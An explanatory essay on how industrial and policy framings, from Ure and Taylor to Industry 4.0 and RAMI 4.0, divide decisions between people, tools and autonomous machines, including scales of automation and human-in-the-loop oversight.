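# How industrial framings define the roles of humans, tools and autonomous machines

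## What does it mean to say that a person decides and a tool executes?

An industrial framing is a description of how people and machines produce things together, including the roles that its writers take for granted. Governments, standards bodies and companies all write them. Two have shaped the European debate: Industry 4.0, a German programme launched in 2011 for production with networked machinery, and Industry 5.0, the European Commission's 2021 vision of human-centric, sustainable and resilient industry. Much of that debate rests on an old and simple picture of work in which a person decides what to do and a tool does it, as when a carpenter decides to cut a plank and the saw cuts it.

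The picture matters outside the workshop because policy documents influence research funding, technical standards and law. Applicants for public funds describe their projects in the funding programme's terms, and committees and legislators adopt vocabulary already in use. In 2019, for example, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* listed keeping a human "in the loop" or "on the loop" among the ways to oversee an AI system. Five years later, the European Union's AI Act made human oversight of high-risk systems a legal duty. When a law adopts a vague term from a guideline, the duty it creates can be vague too.

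### Tools, automation and autonomy

A tool, such as a hammer or a pocket calculator, serves a purpose set entirely by its user. AI researchers use the word in nearly the same sense. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and measures, includes a five-step scale whose first step is "AI as a tool", where the person keeps full control of the task and hands over only the dull parts.

Automation means that a machine performs a task by rules or objectives fixed in advance. *Industrial autonomous systems* (Müller, Müller and colleagues, 2021) starts from the German standard DIN 19233, which describes systems that work step by step through predetermined decision rules or run a continuous process according to defined relationships. A washing machine, for example, fills, heats and spins in an order that an engineer set beforehand. The US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard,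 *Automation* (2003), defines the term more loosely, as a device independently carrying out a function that a human used to perform. This definition covers both a device that follows a fixed rule and one that chooses how to do the task, so it includes much of what other writers call autonomy.

A machine's autonomy is the range of choices it makes without a person's instruction or approval. Müller and colleagues trace the word to the Greek for self-governing and to law and philosophy, where it meant the right of a person or a nation to make decisions without outside interference. In the second half of the twentieth century, engineers applied it to machines, using it to describe a property rather than a right. They wanted to know what a system must be able to do to act sensibly when nobody steps in.

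Engineers still disagree about how much a machine must do to count as autonomous. In the broad sense, autonomy is the absence of human intervention, so a press that stamps metal unattended all night is autonomous. Müller and colleagues prefer a narrower sense, in which the system must also reach its objectives under uncertain conditions. The press doesn't qualify, because it stamps crooked sheets the same way as straight ones. Their definition also lets an industrial autonomous system vary its intermediate goals but not its overriding objectives, which somebody sets before it starts. A person therefore still decides what the work is for, while the machine makes many of the decisions about how to do it.

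Treating autonomy as a property left out authority. A decision right is the recognised authority to make a given choice and have it carried out, and it doesn't always accompany the ability to make that choice. A scheduling program may be able to compute the best plan for a factory but have no right to put it into effect. People can be in a similar position. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), describes how the English exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

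### Scales of automation

Many arrangements lie between the saw and a factory that runs itself. The best-known attempt to put them in order is Sheridan and Verplank's (1978) *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. It distinguished ten ways for an operator and a computer to share a job.

| Level | Division of the job |
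|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything up to handing the computer an instruction to carry out |
| 2 | The computer helps by working out the options |
| 3 | The computer also suggests one option, which the person need not follow |
| 4 | The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not take it |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer selects an action and tells the person in good time to stop it |
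| 7 | The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did |
| 8 | The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks |
| 9 | The computer does the whole job and decides whether to report |
| 10 | The computer decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report |

People at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the scale was a response to that tendency, and its inventors never intended it to guide designers.

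The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. If the operator is away, nothing happens at level 5, whereas at level 6 the action goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person is told afterwards. The scale therefore combines choosing, acting and reporting in a single ranking, and until level 10 it presupposes that somebody other than the machine has decided the job is worth doing.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, graded automation separately for four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. Unlike the 1978 scale, their model was meant for designers, who could use it to decide which functions to automate and how far.

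A machine can score high on one function and low on another because the four functions need different equipment and give the machine different powers. A camera station at the end of a production line photographs every part and computes the likelihood of a crack, so it gathers and analyses information with almost no human help. But an inspector decides whether to scrap the part and drops it in the bin by hand. An old mechanical press senses and selects nothing, yet it performs its action thousands of times a day. Averaging the four scores would give the two machines similar results without showing which functions each one performs.

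*Levels of Automation in Manufacturing*, by Frohm, Lindström and colleagues, similarly divides factory work into physical and cognitive tasks, with a seven-step scale of automation for each. A worker may lift and fasten every part by hand while a screen shows each next step. The physical work is then entirely manual, but the machine does some of the cognitive work. This case doesn't fit the older view that a person decides and a tool executes, because the machine gives the instructions and the person carries them out.

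Müller and colleagues report that some critics, including the US Department of Defense, later doubted that levels were useful at all, and that others argued autonomy has too many dimensions to be ranked on any single scale.

### In, on and out of the loop

Another vocabulary describes how a person is involved while a system runs. Some of its clearest definitions come from the dispute over robotic weapons. In Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a human is in the loop if the weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command, on the loop if the weapon does both under an operator who can override it, and out of the loop if the weapon needs no human input.

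The definitions also apply to production. With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a decision unless a person acts. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, they are absent from the process altogether, as DiNapoli (2026) puts it in *The End of the Loop*, an article on military AI. On the 1978 scale, the boundary between in the loop and on the loop falls between levels 5 and 6.

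*Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces the wording of the 2019 European guidelines, which define human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle and state that this is often neither possible nor desirable. This is a weaker condition than Human Rights Watch's, which requires a human to give a command. A machine that runs by itself but has a stop button that works at every cycle has a human in the loop under the European definition, but only a human on the loop under Human Rights Watch's.

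A person's place in the diagram also doesn't determine how much that person decides. Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous if human supervision was so limited that the human was in effect out of the loop. The EDPS describes a similar situation even where people have the final say. From 2017, police in Durham, in the north of England, used a program called HART to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still decided between custody and rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the program's recommendation. The EDPS borrows the term "quasi-automation" for such arrangements.

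*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) draws a sharper test from the theory of computation. It treats the system as a program that may pause to consult an oracle, an outside source of answers, which in this case is the human. A consultation counts as real only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and an emergency stop does not count as an answer. If the program never really consults the person, the person does "trivial monitoring". If there is one real consultation, at the very end, and the answer is the output, the person performs an "endpoint action". "Involved interaction" requires more than one real consultation, with no limit fixed beforehand.

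Their example is a route planner for a driver. It may present one route to accept or reject, which is trivial monitoring, or several routes to choose from, which is an endpoint action. In the involved version, the driver types "I want to visit my sibling", the program asks about dates and luggage, and it may end up recommending the train. A compulsory signature can put a person in the loop, but by this test it is still trivial monitoring if the signatory can only say yes or no. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) names the levels of its scale after the role left to the user. At the top level the user is an "observer" with activity logs to read and an emergency off switch, which is also trivial monitoring by this test.

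### Six questions and a failed press

Scales and loops mainly describe the middle of a job, with little about where the goal came from or who takes the blame. Six questions cover the whole job: who sets the goal, who plans (works out possible ways to reach it), who chooses among those ways, who executes the choice, who monitors the work and can override it, and who answers for the result.

In an invented example, a factory owes a customer 200 metal parts in 48 hours when one of its two presses fails. Overtime on the second press would cost €3,000, and an outside supplier would charge €4,500. The factory could also make the parts on the second press in normal hours and delay another customer, whose contract sets a €1,200 penalty for late delivery. The answers to the six questions depend on whether the factory leaves the problem to a human planner, a fixed scheduling program or an AI agent,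 which is an AI system that plans and takes a series of actions towards a goal.

| Question | Human planner | Fixed scheduling program | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal? | The plant manager | The manager, through cost figures that staff entered months ago | The manager, in a sentence that the agent has to interpret |
| Who plans? | The planner | The program, from options its developers built in | The agent, which may add options |
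| Who chooses? | The planner | The program, by lowest cost | The agent, within any limits the manager has set |
| Who executes? | The press crew or the supplier | The press crew or the supplier, on the program's orders | The crew or the supplier, while the agent places orders and writes to customers |
| Who monitors and can override? | The manager | The shift supervisor, who can reject the schedule | Whoever reads the agent's log in time |
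| Who answers for the result? | The planner, to the manager | Unclear: the supervisor, the developers or whoever entered the figures | The manager who put the agent to work, at least on paper |

The planner remembers that the other customer received a late delivery in March and will soon decide whether to renew its contract. She asks the crew to stay on and pays the €3,000.

The program compares three numbers and delays the other customer, because €1,200 is the smallest. It has no entry for what happened in March. If someone had put the cost of a second late delivery at €5,000, the same program would have ordered the overtime. In one sense the program chose, but in another the choice belongs to a clerk who copied a penalty clause into a table without any thought of deciding what to do about a broken press. The supervisor who clicks "accept" is what Chiodo and colleagues call a trivial monitor,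 and may still get the blame. They cite Madeleine Elish's term for people in this position, the "moral crumple zone".

Suppose the manager has told the agent to get the parts out on time without upsetting anyone important. The agent reads the correspondence and finds the complaint from March. It then writes to the buyer of the 200 parts to ask whether 120 now and 80 on Monday would be acceptable, an option that was on nobody's list. To do this, it has to decide who counts as important and whether a split delivery is "on time". The manager set the goal, but the agent decided part of what it meant, and no table of figures shows which part.

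The manager can narrow the agent's decision rights without changing the software, for instance by requiring approval for any purchase above €2,000. Where to set such limits depends partly on what the agent has access to. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes whether a person must approve an action, which is a design choice, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action. Because the factory can cancel an overtime shift an hour before it starts but cannot unsend a message telling a customer that the parts will be late, a careful manager might let the agent book the shift without approval but insist on reading the message before it is sent.

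## How was work divided between people and machines before Industry 4.0?

By the 1830s, cotton mills no longer divided work as a carpenter and a saw do, with the person deciding and the tool executing. Andrew Ure, a professor at Glasgow and a keen admirer of the mills, described in *The Philosophy of the Manufacturers* (1835) a system that replaced hand skill with machinery, so that "mere overlookers of machines" would eventually replace skilled workers. He defended this on humane grounds, because a power loom does the heavy work and spares the weaver's muscles. He also thought that the more skilful a workman is, the more "self-willed and intractable" he becomes, and the less fit to be a component of a mechanical system.

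In *Capital Volume One* (1867), Marx noticed that Ure had described the factory in two incompatible ways. In one, workers of many kinds skilfully tend a system of machines. In the other, the factory is a "vast automaton" with mechanical and intellectual organs, all subordinate to the force that drives it. Marx thought the first description could apply to any large-scale use of machinery, while the second fitted the factories that capitalists actually ran. He wrote that a craftsman uses a tool, but in the factory "the machine makes use of him".

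Marx meant this literally. A weaver at a hand loom sets the shuttle moving and can pause when he likes, whereas a factory hand has to follow movements that start in the machine. Because the workers don't start the motion, an owner can replace one with another without stopping production. Marx gave the example of mill owners who ran their factories with relays of workers between 1848 and 1850.

The mill owner still decided how fast the machines ran, and workers experienced his decision as the pace of a machine. Marx quotes the factory inspector Leonard Horner, who regarded finding the fastest safe speed as one of an owner's most important problems. Owners often ran the machines too fast, lost money on breakages and bad work, and had to slow down again. After Parliament limited the working day to ten hours in 1847, they found that they could go faster than Horner had believed possible. By 1862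 the spindles on one common type of spinning machine turned 6,000 times a minute, up from 5,000 in 1839. Marx remarked that workers needed time to learn the difference between machinery and the use that capital made of it.

### Planning leaves the shop floor

Employers could control a spinner's pace by speeding up the engine, but not a machinist's, because a machinist had to make dozens of choices about each piece of metal. When the engineer Frederick Taylor became a gang boss at the Midvale Steel Company in Philadelphia, around 1880, he found that the machinists had agreed among themselves how fast to do each job. He estimated that they were doing about a third of a good day's work.

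Taylor set out to learn what the machinists knew. According to Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Taylor identified twelve variables in cutting metal on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the shape of the tool and the depth of the cut. His experiments lasted 26 years, included 30,000 to 50,000 recorded tests and used more than 800,000 pounds of iron and steel. They produced a special slide rule that gave the best combination of settings for each step. From then on, the machinists had to follow instructions worked out with it.

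Taylor's *Shop Management* (1903) describes the organisation that went with the slide rule. He wrote that "all possible brain work should be removed from the shop" and given to a planning department. The department sent each machinist an instruction card that specified where to start each cut, how deep and how fast to make it, and how long the job should take. Eight specialised bosses replaced the single foreman. Four worked in the planning room, and the other four made sure the men on the floor carried out the instructions.

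Taylor said openly that the system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments", who were therefore cheaper to employ, ran almost all the machines. At the Bethlehem Steel Company, a machine shop more than a quarter of a mile long was run from one planning room. About 95% of the men on the bonus system who did the rough cutting there were former labourers, compared with about 25% of those on the finishing machines, which suggests that the more exacting work still needed people with a trade.

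Taylor is usually remembered for moving decisions from workers to managers, but in *Shop Management* he also moved them from managers to a planning department. He argued that this department should run the works so fully that, in theory, all the managers outside it could be away for a month without anyone noticing. A manager would be what is now called "on the loop", reading only short reports in which an assistant had marked the unusually good and bad results.

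Braverman, an American Marxist and former craftsman, called Taylor's central principle the separation of conception from execution. As he reads it, management collects the workers' knowledge, keeps it to itself, and then uses this monopoly to control each step of the work. The motive is control as much as efficiency, because an employer can't impose a pace on workers who alone know how to do the job. Taylor had to defend this arrangement before a committee of the US House of Representatives. He conceded that many workmen were clever enough to develop a science of their own work, but said they had neither the time nor the money. Braverman took this as an admission that the right to plan belonged to whoever could pay for the study.

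He also quotes an editorial from the journal of the moulders' union, which predicted that a worker who received his knowledge only as detailed instructions would become "an animated tool of the management". The idea that a human decides and a tool executes therefore fits Taylor's shop only if the machinist is counted as part of the tool.

Braverman also claimed that capitalism lowers the skills of the working class as a whole. Adler (2004), in *Skill Trends Under Capitalism and the Socialisation of Production*, objects that American figures suggest the opposite. Machine operators and non-farm labourers fell from 26% of the workforce in 1900 to 12% in 2000, while professional and technical workers rose from 4% to 16%. In 1900, 6% of 17-year-olds had finished high school, compared with more than 80% by the end of the century. Braverman had already argued that such statistics leave out considerable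 skills, such as those of farmers, and that many workers never get to use their education. Adler concedes that these points have some merit but asks why employers kept paying more for educated workers if the jobs didn't require them. He adds that Taylor's methods brought workers some gains, such as fewer accidents and less arbitrary treatment by foremen.

The figures are strong evidence against a general decline in skill. They are much weaker evidence about who plans the work, since a technician with a degree may follow instructions as closely as Taylor's machinists did. Adler considers autonomy the wrong measure of skill and dismisses its use as nostalgia for the independent craftsman. He and Braverman are therefore partly measuring different things, and the objection does not refute Braverman's account of what happened in Taylor's machine shop. According to Cohen's *A Labour Process to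 Nowhere*, other critics complained that Braverman ignored how workers resisted. The machinists at Midvale, for example, fought to keep the pace they had set for themselves.

### Dividing the job by ability

Ure and Taylor divided work with cost and discipline in mind, but after the Second World War American psychologists proposed dividing it by ability. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Henneman, Frick and colleagues (1951) compared what people and machines were good at, so that engineers could decide which parts of air traffic control to automate. Their eleven-entry comparison is named after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

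| People were better at | Machines were better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint sights and sounds | Reacting quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising | Storing information briefly and then erasing it |
| Remembering a great deal for a long time and recalling what is relevant | Calculating and reasoning deductively |
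| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The Fitts list assigns judgement to people and routine work to machines, which supports the view that a human decides and a tool executes. But it assigns judgement to people only because they were better at it in 1951. Under the same method, a task moves to machines once they become better at it than people. Machines have since taken over a good deal of pattern recognition, for example.

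Engineers still cite the Fitts list. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* attributes its long life, despite heavy criticism, to virtues such as being plausible and easy to interpret.

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan argued that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them at all was a mistake. To compare them, an engineer has to describe both in engineering terms, such as speed, force, accuracy and memory. In those terms the person appears as a machine part, and usually a poor one.

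Suppose, for example, that a camera finds cracks in metal parts slightly more reliably than an inspector, but no affordable gripper can load the parts onto the tray. According to the list, the camera should inspect and the inspector should load. Each assignment makes sense on its own, but together they turn a skilled job into eight hours of filling trays. After a year, the inspector may no longer be able to recognise a crack when the camera breaks down.

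### What automation leaves for people

The best-known account of that last problem is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge of University College London. She wrote mainly about process industries, where operators supervise a continuous flow from a control room, and took some examples from aircraft cockpits. She based her argument on other people's studies and what she knew of real plants, and ran no experiment of her own.

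Designers who consider the operator unreliable automate as much as they can. But designers make mistakes too, and these can be a major source of trouble. The operator also keeps the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. Nobody has planned these leftover tasks as a job, and often nobody has thought about what help the operator needs with them.

Most of the operator's remaining work is watching the automatic system and taking over if it fails. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new target level with a few well-timed actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the process swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without practice, and an expert who has only watched for a long time may perform like a beginner. Operators take over when something has already gone wrong, which is when the job requires more skill than usual.

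Operators also need to understand the process, which they learn by controlling it and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would have no chance to acquire. Even a knowledgeable operator needs time to work out the plant's current state. Manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early so they could get a feel for the process before taking over, but there is no time for this in an emergency.

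Watching is no easier, since experiments on vigilance found that even a highly motivated person can't effectively monitor a display where almost nothing happens for longer than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the watcher, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Some plants made operators write down readings to keep them attentive, although people can copy numbers without taking them in. A good control system may also compensate for a developing fault so well that nobody sees the trend until it is too late.

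Bainbridge's most troubling point is that operators can't check a computer's decisions as they happen if it decides faster than they do and takes more into account, which may be why the company installed it. They can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. If human judgement wasn't good enough to make a decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve it. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". This is a problem for level 5 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts only with a person's approval. The operator has a real decision right, but may have no good grounds for using it.

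Bainbridge suggested remedies, most of which cost money or reduce performance. Operators could control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator. If they have to follow the computer's decisions in detail, it should work in a way and at a speed that they can follow, even if that is less efficient. Some failures happen within seconds, so only an automatic response is fast enough. Bainbridge argued that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice in dealing with failures.

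Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She took this as a sign of how much the operators' skill mattered to them. It also shows that workers may not follow a plant's formal division of work when managers are absent.

She also found it ironic that companies trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on their intelligence in situations the instructions didn't cover. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) extends this point to human factors, the discipline that fits technology to people. Its practitioners tend to treat variation in how people work as a fault to eliminate through training, procedures and automation, although few of these would work without people who adapt. By that argument, Taylor's instruction cards worked partly because machinists could cope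 with what the cards left out.

### The factory without people

Many manufacturers in the 1980s hoped to avoid these problems by employing fewer people. Computer-integrated manufacturing (CIM) meant connecting design, planning, machine control and stock-keeping through shared data, so that an order could go from drawing to finished product with little human handling. Its boldest supporters expected unmanned factories that could run with the lights off.

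General Motors put much of this into practice at its Hamtramck assembly plant in Detroit, which opened in 1985 with some 260 robots and a fleet of driverless vehicles to carry parts. The plant still employed thousands of people, but GM meant it as a showpiece for the factory of the future. Amal Nag's *Tricky Technology*, published in the Wall Street Journal in May 1986, reported that Hamtramck was building only 30 to 35 cars an hour, not the planned 60. Robots in the paint shop sprayed one another, and the line stood still while technicians searched for software faults.

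At the same time, GM was running NUMMI, a joint venture with Toyota in Fremont, California. The factory had much plainer equipment and many workers from a GM plant that had closed on the same site, and it soon became one of GM's most productive. A NUMMI worker who saw a defect could pull a cord to stop the line, which few American car workers had the right to do.

GM eventually got Hamtramck running properly, and one bad year doesn't prove that a highly automated factory can't work. But the contrast with NUMMI suggests that GM had misjudged the source of its problems. It had spent heavily on replacing the people who noticed and corrected faults, and then needed many technicians to find and fix faults in the robots.

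### Designing the work and the machine together

In 1951, Eric Trist and Ken Bamforth of the Tavistock Institute in London published a study of English coal mines. Small groups of miners had once done the whole job of getting coal from a short stretch of the coalface and had decided among themselves who did what. After the mines introduced mechanical cutters and conveyors, around forty men worked a much longer face over three shifts, each man with a single task. When one shift did its part badly, the next had to deal with the consequences. Output disappointed the managers, and many miners stayed away from work.

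Trist and other colleagues later found crews in County Durham who used the same machinery but shared out all the tasks themselves and split their pay equally. *Organizational Choice* (1963) compared one such crew with a conventional one. The self-organised crew produced 95% of its coal face's potential output, compared with 78% for the conventional crew, and had less than half the absence rate. Two crews are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways, but the comparison showed that the machinery didn't determine how the men divided the work. These studies led to socio-technical design, the practice of designing technology, jobs and organisation together instead of fitting people to finished technology.

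West Germany made the idea public policy in 1974, when the federal government started a programme for the humanisation of working life. The programme paid companies and researchers to try out better working conditions. Much of the money went towards reducing noise, dust and heavy lifting, which improved conditions but didn't change who had the right to make decisions. Some projects did try to change this. At Volkswagen's engine plant in Salzgitter, small groups assembled whole engines and divided the work among themselves. Volkswagen considered the method too expensive, and the works council, the employees' elected representatives, saw the groups' own spokesmen as rivals. The company didn't continue the method after the trial.

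Other reformers wanted to change the machines as well. Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at the British company Lucas Aerospace, argued in *Architect or Bee?* (1980) that computers were about to do to engineers what Taylor had done to machinists. The title alludes to Marx's remark that even a bad architect, unlike a bee, pictures the building before putting it up. In 1976 Cooley and his fellow shop stewards had proposed about 150 products that Lucas could make instead of weapons. They were claiming the right to set the goal of their work as well as choose the method, and the company rejected the proposal.

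Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, had the narrower aim of letting lathe operators write and correct cutting programs at the machine, instead of receiving them from an office. His group developed software for this. It restored something like a carpenter's relationship to a saw, since the operator decided how to make the part and the computer did the calculations. From 1986, a European project on human-centred computer-integrated manufacturing, with British, Danish and German teams, extended this approach to more of the factory. The Danish team worked on an electronic sketchpad that designers and the shop floor could use to exchange rough drawings, and the German team worked on planning software that left detailed scheduling to the workshop.

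In Germany, Peter Brödner's *Fabrik 2000* (1985) presented manufacturers with a choice between the unmanned factory and groups of skilled workers who would use computers to help them plan and make a whole family of parts. The European Commission's forecasting programme, FAST, took up the second option around 1990 under the name "anthropocentric production systems". It argued, largely on commercial grounds, that Europe had skilled workers and couldn't compete on low wages, so it should make customised, high-quality goods, which depend on people who can make decisions on the spot. The Commission later used similar language for Industry 5.0.

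Few of these systems got beyond prototypes and pilot plants. They relied on public money and on managers willing to give up some control, and a recession in the early 1990s made such managers rarer. By then Western authors had begun to promote Toyota's methods as "lean production". These methods let companies use teamwork and workers' suggestions while keeping tasks standardised, and sceptical boards could see the results for themselves. The advocates of anthropocentric systems had no comparable results to show. Rosenbrock's kind of programming did better, because a workshop could adopt it without reorganising anything else. Manufacturers of machine tools now routinely sell controls that let the operator write the program at the machine.

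## What does Industry 4.0 leave for people to decide?

In 2011 the computer-connected factory, which had disappointed many manufacturers in the 1980s, returned in Germany under a new name. Just before that year's Hannover trade fair, Henning Kagermann, Wolfgang Wahlster and Wolf-Dieter Lukas published an article announcing a fourth industrial revolution. Two days later Chancellor Angela Merkel used their term "Industrie 4.0" in her opening speech. Kagermann was president of acatech, the national academy of engineering, and Wahlster ran the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence. In *Ten Years of Industrie 4.0*, Kagermann and Wahlster (2022) recall that they wanted to make the German economy more resilient after the global financial crisis.

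That November, the federal government adopted the idea. A working group of managers, engineers, researchers and one trade unionist then worked out what it should mean. According to acatech's *Industrie 4.0*, the group presented its recommendations to Merkel on 8 April 2013, and three industry associations founded Plattform Industrie 4.0 the next day to coordinate the work.

### How a cyber-physical factory works

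A cyber-physical system is machinery with embedded computing and network links that senses and acts. *Recommendations for implementing the strategic initiative INDUSTRIE 4.0* (Kagermann, Wahlster and Helbig, 2013), the working group's final report, describes a factory made up of such systems, which exchange information, trigger actions and control one another. Each product has a unique identity and its own data, including its history, current state and alternative routes to completion. The report describes products as if they knew all this and could ask questions such as "where should I be delivered to?". In practice, a tag or printed code on the part can lead to a record in a database.

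Suppose a workshop makes pump housings in many variants. An order creates a record with the drawing, the material, the operations still to do and the delivery date. When a housing arrives at a drilling machine, a reader picks up its code. The machine fetches the settings for that variant, drills the holes and adds the result to the record. Nobody has planned the housing's route in advance, so software then looks for a free machine that can do the next operation, and a driverless vehicle takes the housing there. If that machine breaks down in the meantime, it reports the fault over the network and the software sends the housing somewhere else.

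The working group's example is a car plant. On a conventional assembly line, every car passes the same workstations in the same order. In the new plant, cars move by themselves to whichever workstation they need, so a customer could have a Volkswagen with Porsche seats. By 2022, Kagermann and Wahlster were describing a similar process in terms of a "digital twin", a software model that stays up to date as the product is built. Through its twin, the product selects production services that meet the customer's requirements, as if in a marketplace.

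Data also travels beyond the single machine. Vertical integration, as the working group calls it, connects a factory's sensors with its control systems and the company's planning software. Horizontal integration connects different companies, so a supplier's late delivery can change what a machine does an hour later.

Some of this is ordinary automation. In another example from the 2013 report, a car-body line uses 12% of its energy during breaks in production because the robots, extractors and lasers stay on. The main remedy is for the robots to power down whenever the line pauses, which requires only a rule that an engineer sets in advance. Rerouting a pump housing does involve autonomy, though over a narrow range of choices, because the system itself selects one of several routes.

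### Who configures the factory?

Kagermann and colleagues describe the factory's machines, robots, conveyors and warehouses as autonomous and self-configuring. A few paragraphs later, they also assign configuration to employees, who will "control, regulate and configure" these networks based on targets that depend on the situation.

The two statements are compatible if people set the targets and machines choose the steps. A production manager might ask for all of Friday's orders to be finished on time, using as little energy as possible, and let the network decide how. This division matches Müller and colleagues' definition of industrial autonomy.

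The wording of the report doesn't quite support this division, though. Employees are to configure individual manufacturing steps as well as networks, but the machines were supposed to choose the steps. Employees also work to targets, which suggests that somebody else may have set them. The working group wants value chains that organise themselves and can optimise for cost, availability or use of resources, but it doesn't say who decides how much extra cost a saving in energy is worth. A manager who leaves that decision to the software is no longer setting the whole goal.

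A passage on flexible factories fits better. It describes a factory with no fixed structure, where someone defines configuration rules and software applies them to arrange machines and material flows to suit each situation. Training teaches foremen and operators how this affects the running of the plant. On this reading, people make their decisions before production starts, and machines take over once it is running. Most of the power then lies with the engineers who write the rules, as it did with Taylor's planning department, and a foreman who understands a rule may still have no right to change it.

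The two strands are therefore compatible only if "employees" means different people in different sentences. The report says that employees in general will lose their routine tasks and concentrate on creative ones, but the right to configure the system probably goes to a smaller group.

The working group describes new choices most concretely for customers. A carmaker today may offer a rear wiper on its estate car but not on its saloon, even though it could fit both. In the new factory, buyers can combine such features freely and request last-minute changes, even during manufacture. Workers on the shop floor receive these changes as additional instructions from outside.

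The working group also expected people to keep a key role in quality assurance. Nine years later, Kagermann and Wahlster wanted AI to take over much of that work. Many small automatic checks would catch each error as it occurred and replace the large final inspection. They still left people to deal with the errors, but quality assurance was shifting to machines, as pattern recognition had after the Fitts list assigned it to people.

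### Dictating the job or informing the worker

Kagermann and colleagues warned that companies could use the same smart-factory systems to control every detail of a person's job or to give employees open information for making their own decisions. Data glasses, for instance, can show an assembler one compulsory step after another, or they can show her what is wrong with a part and leave the repair to her. The working group concluded that the quality of work would depend on the scientists and managers who design and introduce smart factories, not on technical constraints.

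The example of the Durham coal crews supports this conclusion, but the conclusion also leaves the choice to scientists and managers. The working group wanted companies to involve employees early in designing the work. It also recommended guidelines, model projects and regular dialogue between employers and unions, but none of its recommendations gives workers a right to reject a design.

The chapter on work warns that employees might feel alienated and less in control as more of their work becomes virtual, and that they might overwork themselves. It also says that semi-skilled workers could lose their jobs, which it calls unacceptable. Its case for letting workers make decisions is mainly practical. It argues that smart factories will be so complex and changeable that they need people who can decide on the spot, so an even more extreme Taylorism is "hardly the most promising way" to introduce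 them. This argument depends on software being unable to handle the complexity by itself. As software improves, the argument gets weaker, and the case for letting workers decide would have to rest on their rights or interests instead.

The text's core team of thirteen authors included Constanze Kurz of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, and Mathias Anbuhl of the trade union confederation DGB was an additional author. The chapter endorses the unions' strategy, "better, not cheaper", under which German industry would compete through technology and skill instead of low wages. The strategy includes more training, stronger participation rights and co-determination, which means that employees' elected representatives share in certain company decisions. The 2013 report therefore doesn't deserve the later criticism from supporters of Industry 5.0 that Industry 4.0 ignored people, whatever companies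 did with the report.

Co-determination gives employees an actual right to share in decisions through their works council. German law already requires an employer to get the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The council can use this right to bargain over whether the data glasses show workers instructions they must follow or only information. It has no comparable veto over the choice of products or the targets set for the network.

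The automatic quality checks that Kagermann and Wahlster proposed in 2022 show how close the two uses can be. In their system, AI follows the actions of workers and robots through cameras and wearable sensors, and detects a wrong action as it happens. The worker responsible then receives an explanation and a checklist for avoiding the error. A trainee might welcome this help, but an experienced fitter who has found a better way to do the job may get the same checklist, which for her is closer to one of Taylor's instruction cards.

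The same article contains both strands of the 2013 report. It calls for skilled people to lead teams of workers and robots. It also calls for the digital twins of products to search for the capabilities they need, while the system coordinates the skills of workers and machines in real time. The worker who leads a team is therefore also one of the resources available to a twin's search.

### The human in the standards

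Machines from different manufacturers can control one another only if they describe themselves in the same way. The working group therefore called for a reference architecture, a general model that all the companies involved could use. Plattform Industrie 4.0 published the resulting model, the Reference Architecture Model Industrie 4.0 (RAMI 4.0), in its *Implementation Strategy Industrie 4.0* (2015), and it has since become an international specification.

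RAMI 4.0 is a three-dimensional grid. One axis follows the life cycle of a thing, from its development to its disposal. Another gives its place in a hierarchy that runs from the single product through the machine and the company to the connected world outside. The third has six layers, which rise from the physical asset through its connections and data to its functions and business purpose. An engineer can use the grid to specify exactly what a piece of information is about. A temperature reading from a press, for example, belongs to a machine in operation, on the information layer. Each asset also gets an "administration shell", a standard digital description that other systems can read to identify the asset and what it can do.

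People appear on the asset layer, along with metal parts, circuit diagrams and documents. Screens and other interfaces connect them to the digital world on the layer above. None of the model's three axes shows who may decide. That is defensible in a model for exchanging data, but if engineers describe a factory only in these terms, their description will place the press precisely without showing who has the right to stop it.

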